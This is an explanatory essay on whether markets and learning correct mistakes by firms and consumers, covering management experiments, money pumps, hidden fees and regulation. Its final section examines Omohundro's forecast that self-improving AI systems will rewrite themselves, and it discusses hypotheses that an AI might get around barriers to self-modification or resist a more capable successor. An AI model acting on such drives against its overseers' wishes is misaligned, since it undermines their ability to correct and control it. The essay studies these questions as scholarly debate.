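Testing whether real competition removes firms' mistakes requires field evidence. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the plant tracked its performance and rewarded good workers. They scored each practice from 1 to 5. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did not know the firms' financial performance.

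Firms with higher management scores were more productive and profitable and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son. These findings are consistent with competition removing bad management, but a survey cannot show whether it does so by closing badly run firms or by frightening their managers into improving. Many badly run firms were still in business in the four rich economies surveyed, so the process was incomplete.

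A correlation could also arise because successful firms can afford better management. Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues therefore ran an experiment at large textile firms near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They randomly assigned 14 plants to receive free help from an international consulting firm and 6 others to serve as controls. Consultants spent a month assessing each plant, then four more months helping managers at the 14 treated plants introduce practices from a list of 38, such as recording why machines broke down, analysing defects daily and tracking the yarn in the storeroom.

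Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the changes raised profits by more than $300,000 a year per plant, while the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market rates. These estimates are imprecise because the study covered so few plants, but the central estimates imply that the changes would have paid for themselves within a year. The firms had not made these changes on their own. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable.

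Competition had not forced the firms to improve, because tariffs protected them from imports and new firms found it hard to raise money. Better-run firms did not take over the market either, because owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family. The number of male relatives available to run plants therefore limited a firm's size. In Winter's bakery example, too, a good rule stays rare because the firm using it does not grow.

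Advice corrected much of the poor management within months, but the improvement only partly lasted. In *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues revisited the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time, but they were still clearly better managed than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but few had spread from one firm to another, so imitation between competitors had done little to improve management in that time.

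### Small bidders in an electricity market

Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller could measure firms' errors more directly in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008), because they knew the firms' bids and costs. They studied the Texas market that balances electricity supply and demand. Each seller submits a schedule of how much power it will supply at each price, and Hortaçsu and Puller calculated what its most profitable schedule would have been, given its rivals' bids.

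The largest seller captured about 79% of the extra profit it could have made from the power market. Many small sellers captured less than a fifth. A small seller has little influence on the price, so it should offer power at close to its cost of production. Instead, these firms submitted offer schedules so steep that they sold little even when the price was well above their costs.

Competition had not removed the error by the end of the data, which cover only the market's early years. The error was unlikely to drive firms out of business, because most electricity in Texas was sold through private contracts and a firm could bid badly in the balancing market while its main business did well. Some of the small sellers were city-owned utilities. The repair rule may explain why large firms bid better. A skilled trading desk costs about the same whatever the firm's size, so it can be worth the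 money for a seller with many power plants but not for a seller with one. If so, the small firms' bad bidding does not necessarily mean they were badly run.

### Fourth downs in American football

Few firms have clearer goals or more closely watched decisions than professional sports teams. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On fourth down it usually kicks the ball away or kicks for three points, because if it tries to advance and fails, its opponents get the ball where the play ended. In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), David Romer examined whether teams in the National Football League (NFL) make this choice well.

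Romer used data from more than 700 games in the 1998, 1999 and 2000 seasons. He estimated how many points each position on the field was worth to the team with the ball, then compared the average result of kicking with that of trying to advance. He looked only at the first quarter, when teams have little reason to pursue anything but the largest possible lead. Since teams seldom tried to advance on fourth down, he estimated their chances of success from similar plays on third down. His estimates favoured trying to advance on 1,068 fourth downs, and teams kicked on 959 of them.

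Teams made the mistake often, but each instance only slightly reduced their chance of winning. Romer estimates that better choices would win a team about one extra game every three seasons. Luck alone moves an evenly matched team's total by around two wins in a 16-game season, so an owner who judged coaches by their results could hardly notice the difference. Losing teams also stay in business, because the league shares television income among all teams and gives the weakest ones the first choice of new players.

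Alchian had described why imitation might preserve such a habit. People who follow an accepted rule avoid decisions that become "inexcusable" if they turn out badly, while those who depart from it and fail look like "reckless violators of tried-and-true rules". A coach who tries to advance and fails may lose his job, but he is less likely to be blamed for losing after a kick, because every other coach kicks too.

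The habit persisted long after Romer published his findings. In *What Was Lost?* (2019), Derrick Yam and Michael Lopez examined seasons from 2004 to 2016 and estimated that better fourth-down choices would still have won each team about 0.4 more games a year. Teams had begun to hire analysts, and in February 2018 the Philadelphia Eagles won the championship after a season in which their coach often followed analysts' advice to try to advance on fourth down. Behaviour then changed quickly, and by 2021 teams tried to advance on about one fourth down in five, compared with about one in eight in the years Romer studied.

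The advice was available for more than a decade before most coaches acted on it, and it probably spread partly because coaches imitated a visible success. Changes in the game that made attacking easier may also explain part of the rise in attempts to advance. The habit of kicking weakened without any team having to fail, but many coaches still kick when trying to advance would be better according to the analysts' models.

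## Buyers who make mistakes and sellers who profit from them

Competition is even less likely to eliminate shoppers than football teams. A household that overpays for printer ink keeps buying things, so selection can do little to correct its mistakes. That leaves two ways for buyers to improve: they can learn from their losses, or a rival seller can point out a mistake to win their business. Economists have tested whether people learn from their losses by trying to exploit them in laboratory experiments.

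### Money pumps in the laboratory

The experiments rely on a mistake that two psychologists reported, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

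In one experiment, people chose between a safe bet and a long shot, each worth about $3.85 on average, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a preference reversal. When the bets were for real money, this happened in 32% of choices. The opposite reversal happened in only 5%, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down enough, which inflates the price of the long shot most.

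Economists doubted the result. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics", but the reversals remained. Among subjects who played for money, 70% of choices of the safe bet conflicted with the prices they named. Braga (2003) reviews this and later studies in *Preference Reversal*.

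People who choose one bet but put a higher price on the other rarely have circular preferences. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also asked subjects to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Only 10% of the reversals they could classify involved circular preferences. In about two thirds, the subject had overpriced the long shot, for instance by asking $5 for it and then choosing $4 in cash over it.

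A money pump works on people whose prices contradict their preferences. Suppose a woman prefers a safe bet to a long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safe bet back for $3. She has lost $2 and has neither bet.

In 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien traded against people whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them. Each subject had a stake of $7, chose one bet from each of six pairs, priced all twelve bets, then repeated both tasks. In one treatment, the experimenters ran one round of trades on every pair where the subject had chosen one bet but priced the other higher. They had told subjects only that they might make any trade consistent with the subjects' answers.

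| Treatment | Reversals per subject, first run | Reversals per subject, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The subject loses the price gap in each round. On these averages, the amount a subject could lose from one round per reversal fell by 64% in the pumped group, from about $7.90 to $2.80, and by 37% in the other group. People therefore seem to have learned something from losing money, but they still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs. The pumped group also started with more reversals than the other group and ended with about as many, so part of its improvement may have been due to chance.

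Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a harsher design in 1990. They pumped each subject repeatedly on the same pair of bets until the subject's prices and choices agreed. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair and took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Only 5 of those 29 reversed on a second pair, and none on a third. By the third pair, 40 people had gone through the pump at least once, and 1 of them reversed, compared with 6 of the 43 who had not.

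Braga objects that Chu and Chu's subjects never played the bets, so they only had to give answers that matched and had no reason to think about what the bets were worth to them. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, therefore tested whether the lesson carried over to choices that nobody could exploit. Subjects who faced a money pump also stopped reversing on hypothetical bets, including bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did so mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot. Since overpricing the long shot is the most common cause of reversals, they seem to have corrected the actual mistake. Cherry and Shogren later found that people learned the same lesson from made-up examples of money pumps, without losing any money.

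The pump also made a small mistake expensive. The economist Glenn Harrison calculated that a reversal in ordinary experiments of this kind cost a subject about 12 cents if the experimenter played out that decision. Braga thinks the true loss could be several times higher, because Harrison could observe only part of it. Even then, it would be well below the $3.27 that the average pumped subject lost in a round of trading.

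Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that we can learn much about ordinary buyers from these experiments. Outside the laboratory, people usually meet such an obvious money pump only in confidence tricks. They protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring strangers who make offers on the doorstep, and these rules work even if their preferences are inconsistent.

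### What ordinary trading teaches

People learn less from a market without a money pump. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had groups of five people compete to sell a bet. The person who asked the least sold it at the second-lowest asking price, and the other four had to play it. Each group repeated the auction five times. By the fifth auction, people still made mistakes, but no longer mostly in one direction. Among people who preferred the safe bet, the share who asked more for the long shot fell from 75% in the first auction to 28% in the fifth. Among those who preferred the long shot, the share who asked more for the safe bet rose from 8% to 33%.

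Loomes and colleagues suspected that the decline in preference reversals in Cox and Grether's auctions had little to do with learning. Traders who are unsure what something is worth tend to move their bids towards the last market price, even when it contains no useful information. In these auctions the market price was always one of the lowest asking prices, so imitating it lowered traders' asking prices for the long shot. When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this effect, repeated trading reduced the gap between people's buying and selling prices but did not reduce preference reversals.

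They also point out that a market punishes only some mistakes. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to a man who bids $8 for it in an auction. If the price is $4, he gets a bargain, and if it is $10, he doesn't get the mug. He learns that he bid too much only if the price falls between $5 and $8. A bidder can therefore go through many auctions with the wrong idea of what he wants to pay.

The best-known evidence from real markets concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would have paid for it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave 148 people at a sports memorabilia show one of two souvenirs and offered to swap it for the other. Because he had handed them out at random, about half should have wanted to swap. About 45% of the dealers did, but only 23% of the other visitors. People who are reluctant to swap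 miss good trades, and a seller can exploit their reluctance by offering a free trial and then charging them to keep the product.

This comparison does not show whether the dealers learned from trading or whether people who hate parting with their possessions never become dealers. List ran a further test to separate the two explanations and concluded that experience itself had a significant effect. He later assigned trading experience at random and again found that it reduced the endowment effect. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard (2010) got a similar result in the laboratory by forcing some people to trade. Those people later swapped goods freely, while people who had been allowed to refuse remained reluctant. The first group may have learned mainly that trading is harmless, and less about the value of the goods.

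List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, also created market experience themselves, among more than 380 children and teenagers aged 6 to 18. They then tested whether each person's choices could all come from one consistent set of preferences. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational in this sense.

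So learning explains at least part of the difference between dealers and other people, but it did not remove every mistake. In 2002, List found that professional card dealers sometimes valued a set of good cards more highly than the same set with some worn cards added. A dealer can see at once that he has missed a good swap, but he may never compare those two sets side by side.

### Why rivals don't explain the trick

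A seller's competitors could still warn buyers who don't learn for themselves. If a hotel overcharges for parking, its rivals could seemingly attract customers by pointing this out. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why rivals may stay silent even if advertising is free.

In their example, a room costs a Hilton hotel $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but they spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service during their stay, and these extras cost the hotel nothing. Each guest therefore brings in $20 more than the room price, and competition pushes that price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for the room, gives the extras away and tells everyone about Hilton's charges.

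Transparent attracts no guests. A guest who learns about Hilton's charges from Transparent's advertisement can book Hilton's $80 room, bring a mobile phone and take a taxi instead of parking. If she would pay $10 to avoid this trouble, Hilton effectively costs her $90, while Transparent costs $100. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, because teaching customers makes them less profitable to every seller, including the one that taught them.

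The trick works only if enough guests remain unaware, because their spending pays for the cheap room. The table extends the example to hotels with a mix of guests, on the assumption that competition leaves the hotels with no profit.

| Share of guests unaware of the extras | Room price | Total paid by an unaware guest | Cost to an informed guest, including $10 of trouble | Price at Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
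| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 | $100 |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 | $100 |

In the last row, informed guests do better at Transparent, so hiding the charges no longer pays. With α as the share of unaware customers, e as the cost of avoiding the extra and p as the most a seller can charge for it, hidden prices survive when

α > e / p

which here means when more than half of the guests are unaware. Below that share, the hotels reveal their prices, charge $10 for the extras and $90 for the room, and every guest buys both.

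The hotels in the table gain nothing from the trick. In the 60% row, each unaware guest overpays by $8, all of which subsidizes the informed guests' cheap rooms. Each informed guest wastes $10 of effort avoiding extras that cost nothing to provide. Unaware guests overpay only when other guests know the trick. When nobody does, they pay exactly the cost of their stay, although they could have spent less by planning ahead.

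Many real products are priced like Hilton's rooms. Only 3% of people who buy a printer say they know what printing will cost them. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, found a printer on sale for $29.99 with its first cartridges included. Printing the recommended 500 pages a month would use about $2,400 of ink over four years. When the British Treasury surveyed bank customers, about half said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services.

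Experiments on eBay show that sellers earn more by moving part of the price into the shipping charge. In one set of 80 auctions that Laibson describes, sellers received an average of $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including shipping, when it cost $3.99. If buyers had fully accounted for the charge, they would have bid $3.99 less and the total would have been the same. In auctions for iPods, another team found that an extra dollar of shipping raised revenue by $1.13 if buyers saw the charge only at checkout. If the charge appeared at the top of the page, revenue still rose by $0.66, more than half as much.

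Customers learn about fees they pay repeatedly. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer of these fees the longer they hold an account, and their model allows for this learning. Suppose a bank charges $20 whenever a balance falls too low, a customer can avoid the fee with $2 worth of effort, and the situation arises ten times. If unaware customers pay five times before they catch on, the bank can keep hiding the fee as long as more than 20% of its customers start out unaware. If they catch on after two payments, more than 50% must start out unaware. If they catch on after one, the bank can't keep hiding the fee, however many customers start out unaware.

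But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and sellers invent new fees. Gabaix and Laibson consider the new fees most important, and suggest that each fee starts out hidden and expensive, then gets cheaper as people notice it. One of their examples is a Chase credit card that charged no interest on debt transferred from other cards. The small print allowed the bank to put a customer's payments towards the transferred debt first, so new purchases kept collecting interest. A customer who understood this could avoid this interest by transferring a debt and never buying anything with the card.

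Adding sellers may not help buyers much either. If buyers misjudge how good each product is, they tend to buy the one they overrate most, and its seller can charge extra for it. Laibson shows that when these errors follow a bell curve, going from 10 sellers to 1,000 reduces the markup by only about half. With a million sellers, the markup is still about a third of what it was with 10. Because buyers' errors let sellers charge more, each seller profits from keeping its product hard to compare.

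### Paying not to go to the gym

Buyers can lose money by misjudging themselves as well as by missing hidden prices. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract paid more than $70 a month and went 4.3 times on average, so each visit cost them more than $17. The same clubs sold a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. Over their whole membership, these members paid about $600 more than they would have with passes.

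The prices were on display, so the members probably misjudged how often they would go. In a small survey, health club members expected about 9.5 visits a month. At that rate, a $70 contract costs less than $7.50 a visit and is the better deal.

Some gym members might have wanted a flat fee because it makes the next visit free, which encourages them to go. The fee could then have been worth paying by their own values, but this doesn't explain why they were slow to leave. Monthly members typically cancelled more than two months after their last visit. They were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had signed up for a whole year, even though the monthly members paid extra for the right to quit at any time. DellaVigna and Malmendier think people are overconfident about their future self-control, including their ability to get round to cancelling.

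These losses can last because each one is small and easy to overlook. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied what happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card. The customer has to enter the new card number to keep a subscription, which makes her think about whether she still wants it. Cancellations jump in the months when cards are replaced. Einav and colleagues estimate that customers' inattention raises sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

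### When exploiters compete with one another

However, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market, buyers with inconsistent preferences cannot fall victim to a money pump, which they call a Dutch book. One of them also co-wrote the hotel example, so the results presumably don't contradict each other.

Laibson's lecture illustrates the proof with a woman who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. On any day, she gives each later day half the weight of the present one. Today she therefore cares equally about tomorrow and the day after, and she expects to still care equally about them when tomorrow comes. She is wrong, because she will then want to eat more at once and leave less for the next day.

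A lone trader can exploit this. Today he offers to even out her last two days for a small fee in food, and tomorrow he offers to undo the change for another fee. She accepts both times because each trade seems to her at least as good as refusing.

| | Food on the three days, one trader | Food on the three days, competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
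| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

If she deals with only one trader, she ends up with less food on every day. If many traders compete for her business, they undercut one another until she can swap a unit of food on one day for a unit on another. She still changes her mind, but she ends up with the food she started with. A woman who foresaw her change of mind wouldn't lose food even to a lone trader.

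Competition protects her only from losing food outright. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for three days. She trades at competitive prices to get 3, 1.5 and 1.5 today, then 3, 2 and 1 tomorrow. She still has 6 units in total. Yet on each of the three days, judging by that day's values, she would rather have kept what she had at the start. Her losses come from her own change of mind and not from an exploiter, so competition can't prevent them.

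The proof requires that her enjoyment of one day's food doesn't depend on what she eats on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition that also rules out Dutch books. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), which contains an earlier version of the proof, assumes that trading is free. If each trade had a small fee, the woman in the table would pay it twice and end up with the food she started with. Someone who correctly predicted her own behaviour would not have traded. Yariv and Laibson find that Dutch books become plausible when trading is costly, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

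The two models differ in which prices the buyer compares. The woman with the food misjudges her own future wishes, but she sees every price and can go to another trader each day. The hotel guest compares room prices and overlooks other charges, and once she has checked in, only one seller offers parking. Sellers compete on the price that buyers look at. As the economist Köszegi notes, this competition returns much of the profit from buyers' mistakes to them, which can limit or even remove the harm. In the hotel market, though, part of that money goes to guests who made no mistake.

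Laibson illustrates the same point more simply. A man who believes that eating an apple will save his life would pay $10 million for one, but he can buy it at the normal price because many farms sell apples. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, that farmer can charge him whatever he is willing to pay. People joining a gym are more like the man who can buy from any farm, because they can compare clubs. Once they have stopped going and forgotten to cancel, no other club is competing for their monthly fee.

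### Rules against hidden fees

If competitors have no reason to inform buyers, a government can require sellers to do it. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in May 2025 requires hotels, holiday rentals and sellers of live-event tickets to advertise a total price that includes all compulsory fees. A month earlier, Britain had banned compulsory fees that appear only late in a purchase, and its ban covers most consumer goods and services.

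Compulsory fees differ from Hilton's extras because a guest who knows about them still has to pay them. Suppose the $20 is a compulsory "resort fee". An informed guest then pays $100 at either hotel, so she no longer has a reason to prefer Hilton. But guests who miss Transparent's advertisement still see a room for $80 at Hilton and one for $100 at Transparent, and they choose Hilton. Gabaix and Laibson find that when a fee is unavoidable and some buyers remain unaware of it whatever sellers advertise, the only stable outcome is that sellers hide it.

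The ticket seller StubHub was once in Transparent's position. In 2014 it began including its fees in its displayed prices, while competitors still added theirs at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021), by Thomas Blake and colleagues, describes an experiment StubHub ran the next year. Customers who saw the fees only at checkout spent about 21% more than those who saw them from the start, and even experienced customers responded to the difference. StubHub went back to hiding its fees until checkout. A rule that makes every seller include fees in displayed prices removes the disadvantage of doing so, since no competitor can then advertise a lower price that leaves them out.

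Not all sellers complied immediately. In November 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority said it had checked more than 400 businesses for misleading prices. It opened investigations into eight of them, including ticket sellers, driving schools and a gym chain, and wrote to 100 others about their fees or sales tactics.

Subscriptions have been harder to regulate. The FTC also wrote a rule that would have made cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step. The FTC has continued to bring individual cases under older laws. In August 2025 it sued the company behind LA Fitness over how difficult it was to cancel a gym membership. The following month, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to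 cancel.

The new price rules cover only charges that the buyer cannot refuse. A hotel can still advertise an $80 room and charge heavily for optional parking, as Hilton does in the example. Gabaix and Laibson doubt that disclosure would work well for such charges, because a bank account can come with thousands of possible fees and no single figure sums them up. Singapore instead capped the surcharge hotels could add to an international phone call at 30 Singapore cents. Such a cap protects guests who never read the price list, but regulators have to write a new cap for each extra that hotels invent.

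## The forecast that AI systems will remove their own irrationality

Steve Omohundro predicted that AI systems would be better at removing their weaknesses than regulation or natural selection is, because a machine that can examine and rewrite itself can repair weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Regulators cap a hidden charge only after hotels have invented it, and natural selection removes a weakness only after some animals have left fewer offspring because of it.

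Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, illustrates the difference with a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among car bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring than those that attacked them. But the bird's ancestors had never encountered one, so selection had never acted on the weakness.

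### From self-improvement to expected utility

Omohundro set out the argument in two papers. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) claims that self-improvement leads systems towards the kind of agent that von Neumann described, and *The basic AI drives* (2008) applies this to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Together with his talks from those years, they give an argument in five steps:

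1. A capable system with a goal will try to improve itself, because an improvement makes all its later actions more effective.
2. A system that does not act as an expected utility maximiser has weaknesses that can cost it resources.
3. A self-improving system will look for all its weaknesses, including those that nobody is exploiting.
4. It will repair the ones that are not too expensive to repair.
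5. Self-improving systems will therefore act more and more like expected utility maximisers, whatever design they start from.

Omohundro thought it would be hard to show that a machine with a complicated history must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so he argued instead that breaking them wastes resources. Everything a machine does uses space, time, matter and energy, so almost any goal gives it a reason not to waste them. An agent may know the outcome of each choice, it may know only the odds, as in roulette, or it may have to judge the odds itself, as in a horse race. Omohundro claimed that an agent with no weaknesses in any of these situations must act as an expected utility maximiser.

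A system has to understand itself to find its weaknesses before they cause losses. Omohundro imagined one with formal models of its program, its hardware and the logic it reasons in, so that it could work out the effects of a change before making it. Searching for improvements need not take up most of its time. He cited an algorithm that Marcus Hutter published in 2002. It spends most of its time running the best method it has found for a problem and the rest looking for a proof that another method is better. On large enough problems, it takes no more than about five times as long as the fastest possible method. Omohundro conceded that the algorithm was not directly practical, and said in 2007 that nobody had yet built a self-improving system of the kind he described.

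Thinking uses resources, so at some point a system gains more by acting than by looking for further improvements. Omohundro therefore expected real systems only to approximate expected utility maximisers.

### Would a system change itself?

Omohundro thought that even a chess program would try to improve itself if it were capable enough, and that barriers would not stop it. A system that could not edit its own code might build a second system with the improvements, or hire someone else to make them. But a change that altered the system's goals by mistake would lead it to pursue the wrong goals in everything it did afterward, so he concluded that systems would study themselves closely before changing anything.

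The same danger could lead a system not to change itself at all. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear advanced AI. The successor might pursue different goals and be too powerful to stop. Salib uses words like "fear" as metaphors, and the argument requires only that the system acts as if it had such attitudes. A system that knew how to pass on its goals reliably would have less reason to fear a successor, so this fear may delay self-improvement more than it prevents it.

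Human behavior offers another test of Omohundro's claim. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out that if almost any goal leads an intelligent agent to improve itself, most people should be trying to become more rational. Many don't, and some have thought it wrong to try. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Omohundro showed a wide range of AI systems could develop a drive to improve themselves, but not that they probably would.

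The comparison with people is limited because self-improvement is much harder for them. A person who wants to reason better needs years of study and cannot edit her own brain. If a machine can make the same improvement by changing a few lines of code, people's reluctance to improve themselves is weak evidence of what the machine will do.

Bales also doubts that we should expect AI systems to modify themselves, but he thinks the forecast doesn't depend on it. Developers work hard to make their systems more capable, customers and investors favour the most capable ones, and AI increasingly helps to build AI. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, these efforts to improve it could remove them even if no system rewrites itself.

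### Avoiding losses without maximising expected utility

A system that tried to avoid every sure loss might still not become an expected utility maximiser. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows it must. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents whose preferences satisfy the four axioms, but it does not show that other agents suffer losses. Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closer, because it shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid policies that are worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

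Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar with the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still prefer neither, even with the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences.

An exploiter might seem able to use the gap to take the woman's money. She owns the egg, and he offers her the album for it. She has no objection, so she may accept. He then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. If she accepts again, she has the egg she started with and a dollar less.

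Unlike the agent with circular preferences, she could have refused either trade without acting against her preferences. Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she refuses to pay a dollar to get it back, so she keeps the album.

The rule would be a burden if it ever forced her to take the worse of two options. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. She prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Since her strict preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. If she knows which offers are coming and reasons backwards from the last one, she will see that turning down A leaves only worse options and will keep A, so she will never face this choice.

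Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had helped to develop the original argument, was not persuaded. He replied that if an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump, and the agent would not object because it had no preference against the swap. He concluded that money pumps support both completeness and transitivity, and that the complete class theorem then shows that the agent must maximise expected utility.

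Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would refuse exactly the swaps that complete the pump. He added that the familiar money pump argument rules out only circular preferences, while transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that behaved this way. He compared Thornley's case to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He said his agent could be as powerful as anyone liked and have firm preferences about most things.

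Thornley is right that the cited theorems do not establish Omohundro's claim. But Thornley's rule has drawbacks, because the agent has to remember what it has turned down and foresee what it will be offered. An agent that blocks every loss may also miss gains. Suppose Alice and Bob run a business and accept a deal only if neither of them loses by it. One deal would cost Alice $1 and earn Bob $3, and another would cost Bob $1 and earn Alice $3. They refuse both, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 better off.

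They can solve this by judging the deals together. If many small deals arrive, they can capture every shared gain only if they weigh Alice's dollars against Bob's at a constant rate. For example, if they let Alice lose $2 so that Bob gains $1, but refuse to let her lose $1 so that he gains $2, reversing both decisions would leave each of them $1 better off. Looking for missed gains therefore pushes them towards complete preferences, even though nobody can exploit their incomplete ones.

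Thornley accepts that developers who try to build the most powerful agent possible may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He objects to Omohundro's forecast that a powerful agent that starts out different will turn itself into one to avoid money pumps. Thornley's rule gives such an agent another way to protect itself.

### What the forecast predicts

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem. Even if every advanced AI system maximised expected utility, we could not infer from that alone how any of them would behave, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

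The same method can explain away a money pump. In an example from Bales, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent made no mistake if it wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares the agent to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline has not exploited her if she wanted the trip.

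Shah argued that the theorems alone do not show that AI is dangerous, but he still thought people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that training usually rewards a system for its results. A system that runs in circles gets worse results, so training tends to remove that behavior even if some strange utility function could justify it.

This reply adds a premise about training to the theorem. Teenagers in a pretend stock market might trade only to make the share prices show funny numbers. A shrewd classmate could take all their play money without exploiting them, because they don't care about the money. But they would soon run out of it and stop affecting prices. Similarly, training that rewards a result favours systems that achieve it, whatever they would otherwise prefer.

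Grace argues that pressure towards coherence can affect a system even when its behaviour looks consistent from the outside. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to stay there. The second wants to go out, but one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both couples are behaving the same way, but the second has a reason to change what it is doing.

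An AI assistant could have a similar conflict. In Grace's example, it agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant is trying to save money and get a good membership, but weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it has reason to correct itself, even though some utility function would make this sequence ideal. Its developer and user have similar reasons to correct it.

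Grace expects such corrections to be modest. A system that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls, depending on the offer, will probably settle on a single figure, such as twelve, rather than an elaborate preference for particular sequences of trades. It will then pursue much the same aims with less of the waste that comes from inconsistency, as when two people who want to go to different places keep swapping the driver's seat and get less far than either would alone.

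Her argument answers Shah's objection but doesn't establish how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people still make choices that violate expected utility theory after hundreds of thousands of years. Computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution a very long time, so human history is a poor guide to how fast machines would change. It is also unclear how a system with inconsistent preferences should correct them, or whether its own standards would always favor doing so.

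Bales accepts that Shah's objection defeats the simplest version of the forecast. To predict what an AI system will do, we have to know something about its goals, such as whether they concern lasting results in the world. He suggests that we may learn more from knowing this than from expected utility theory.

### Which weaknesses are worth repairing

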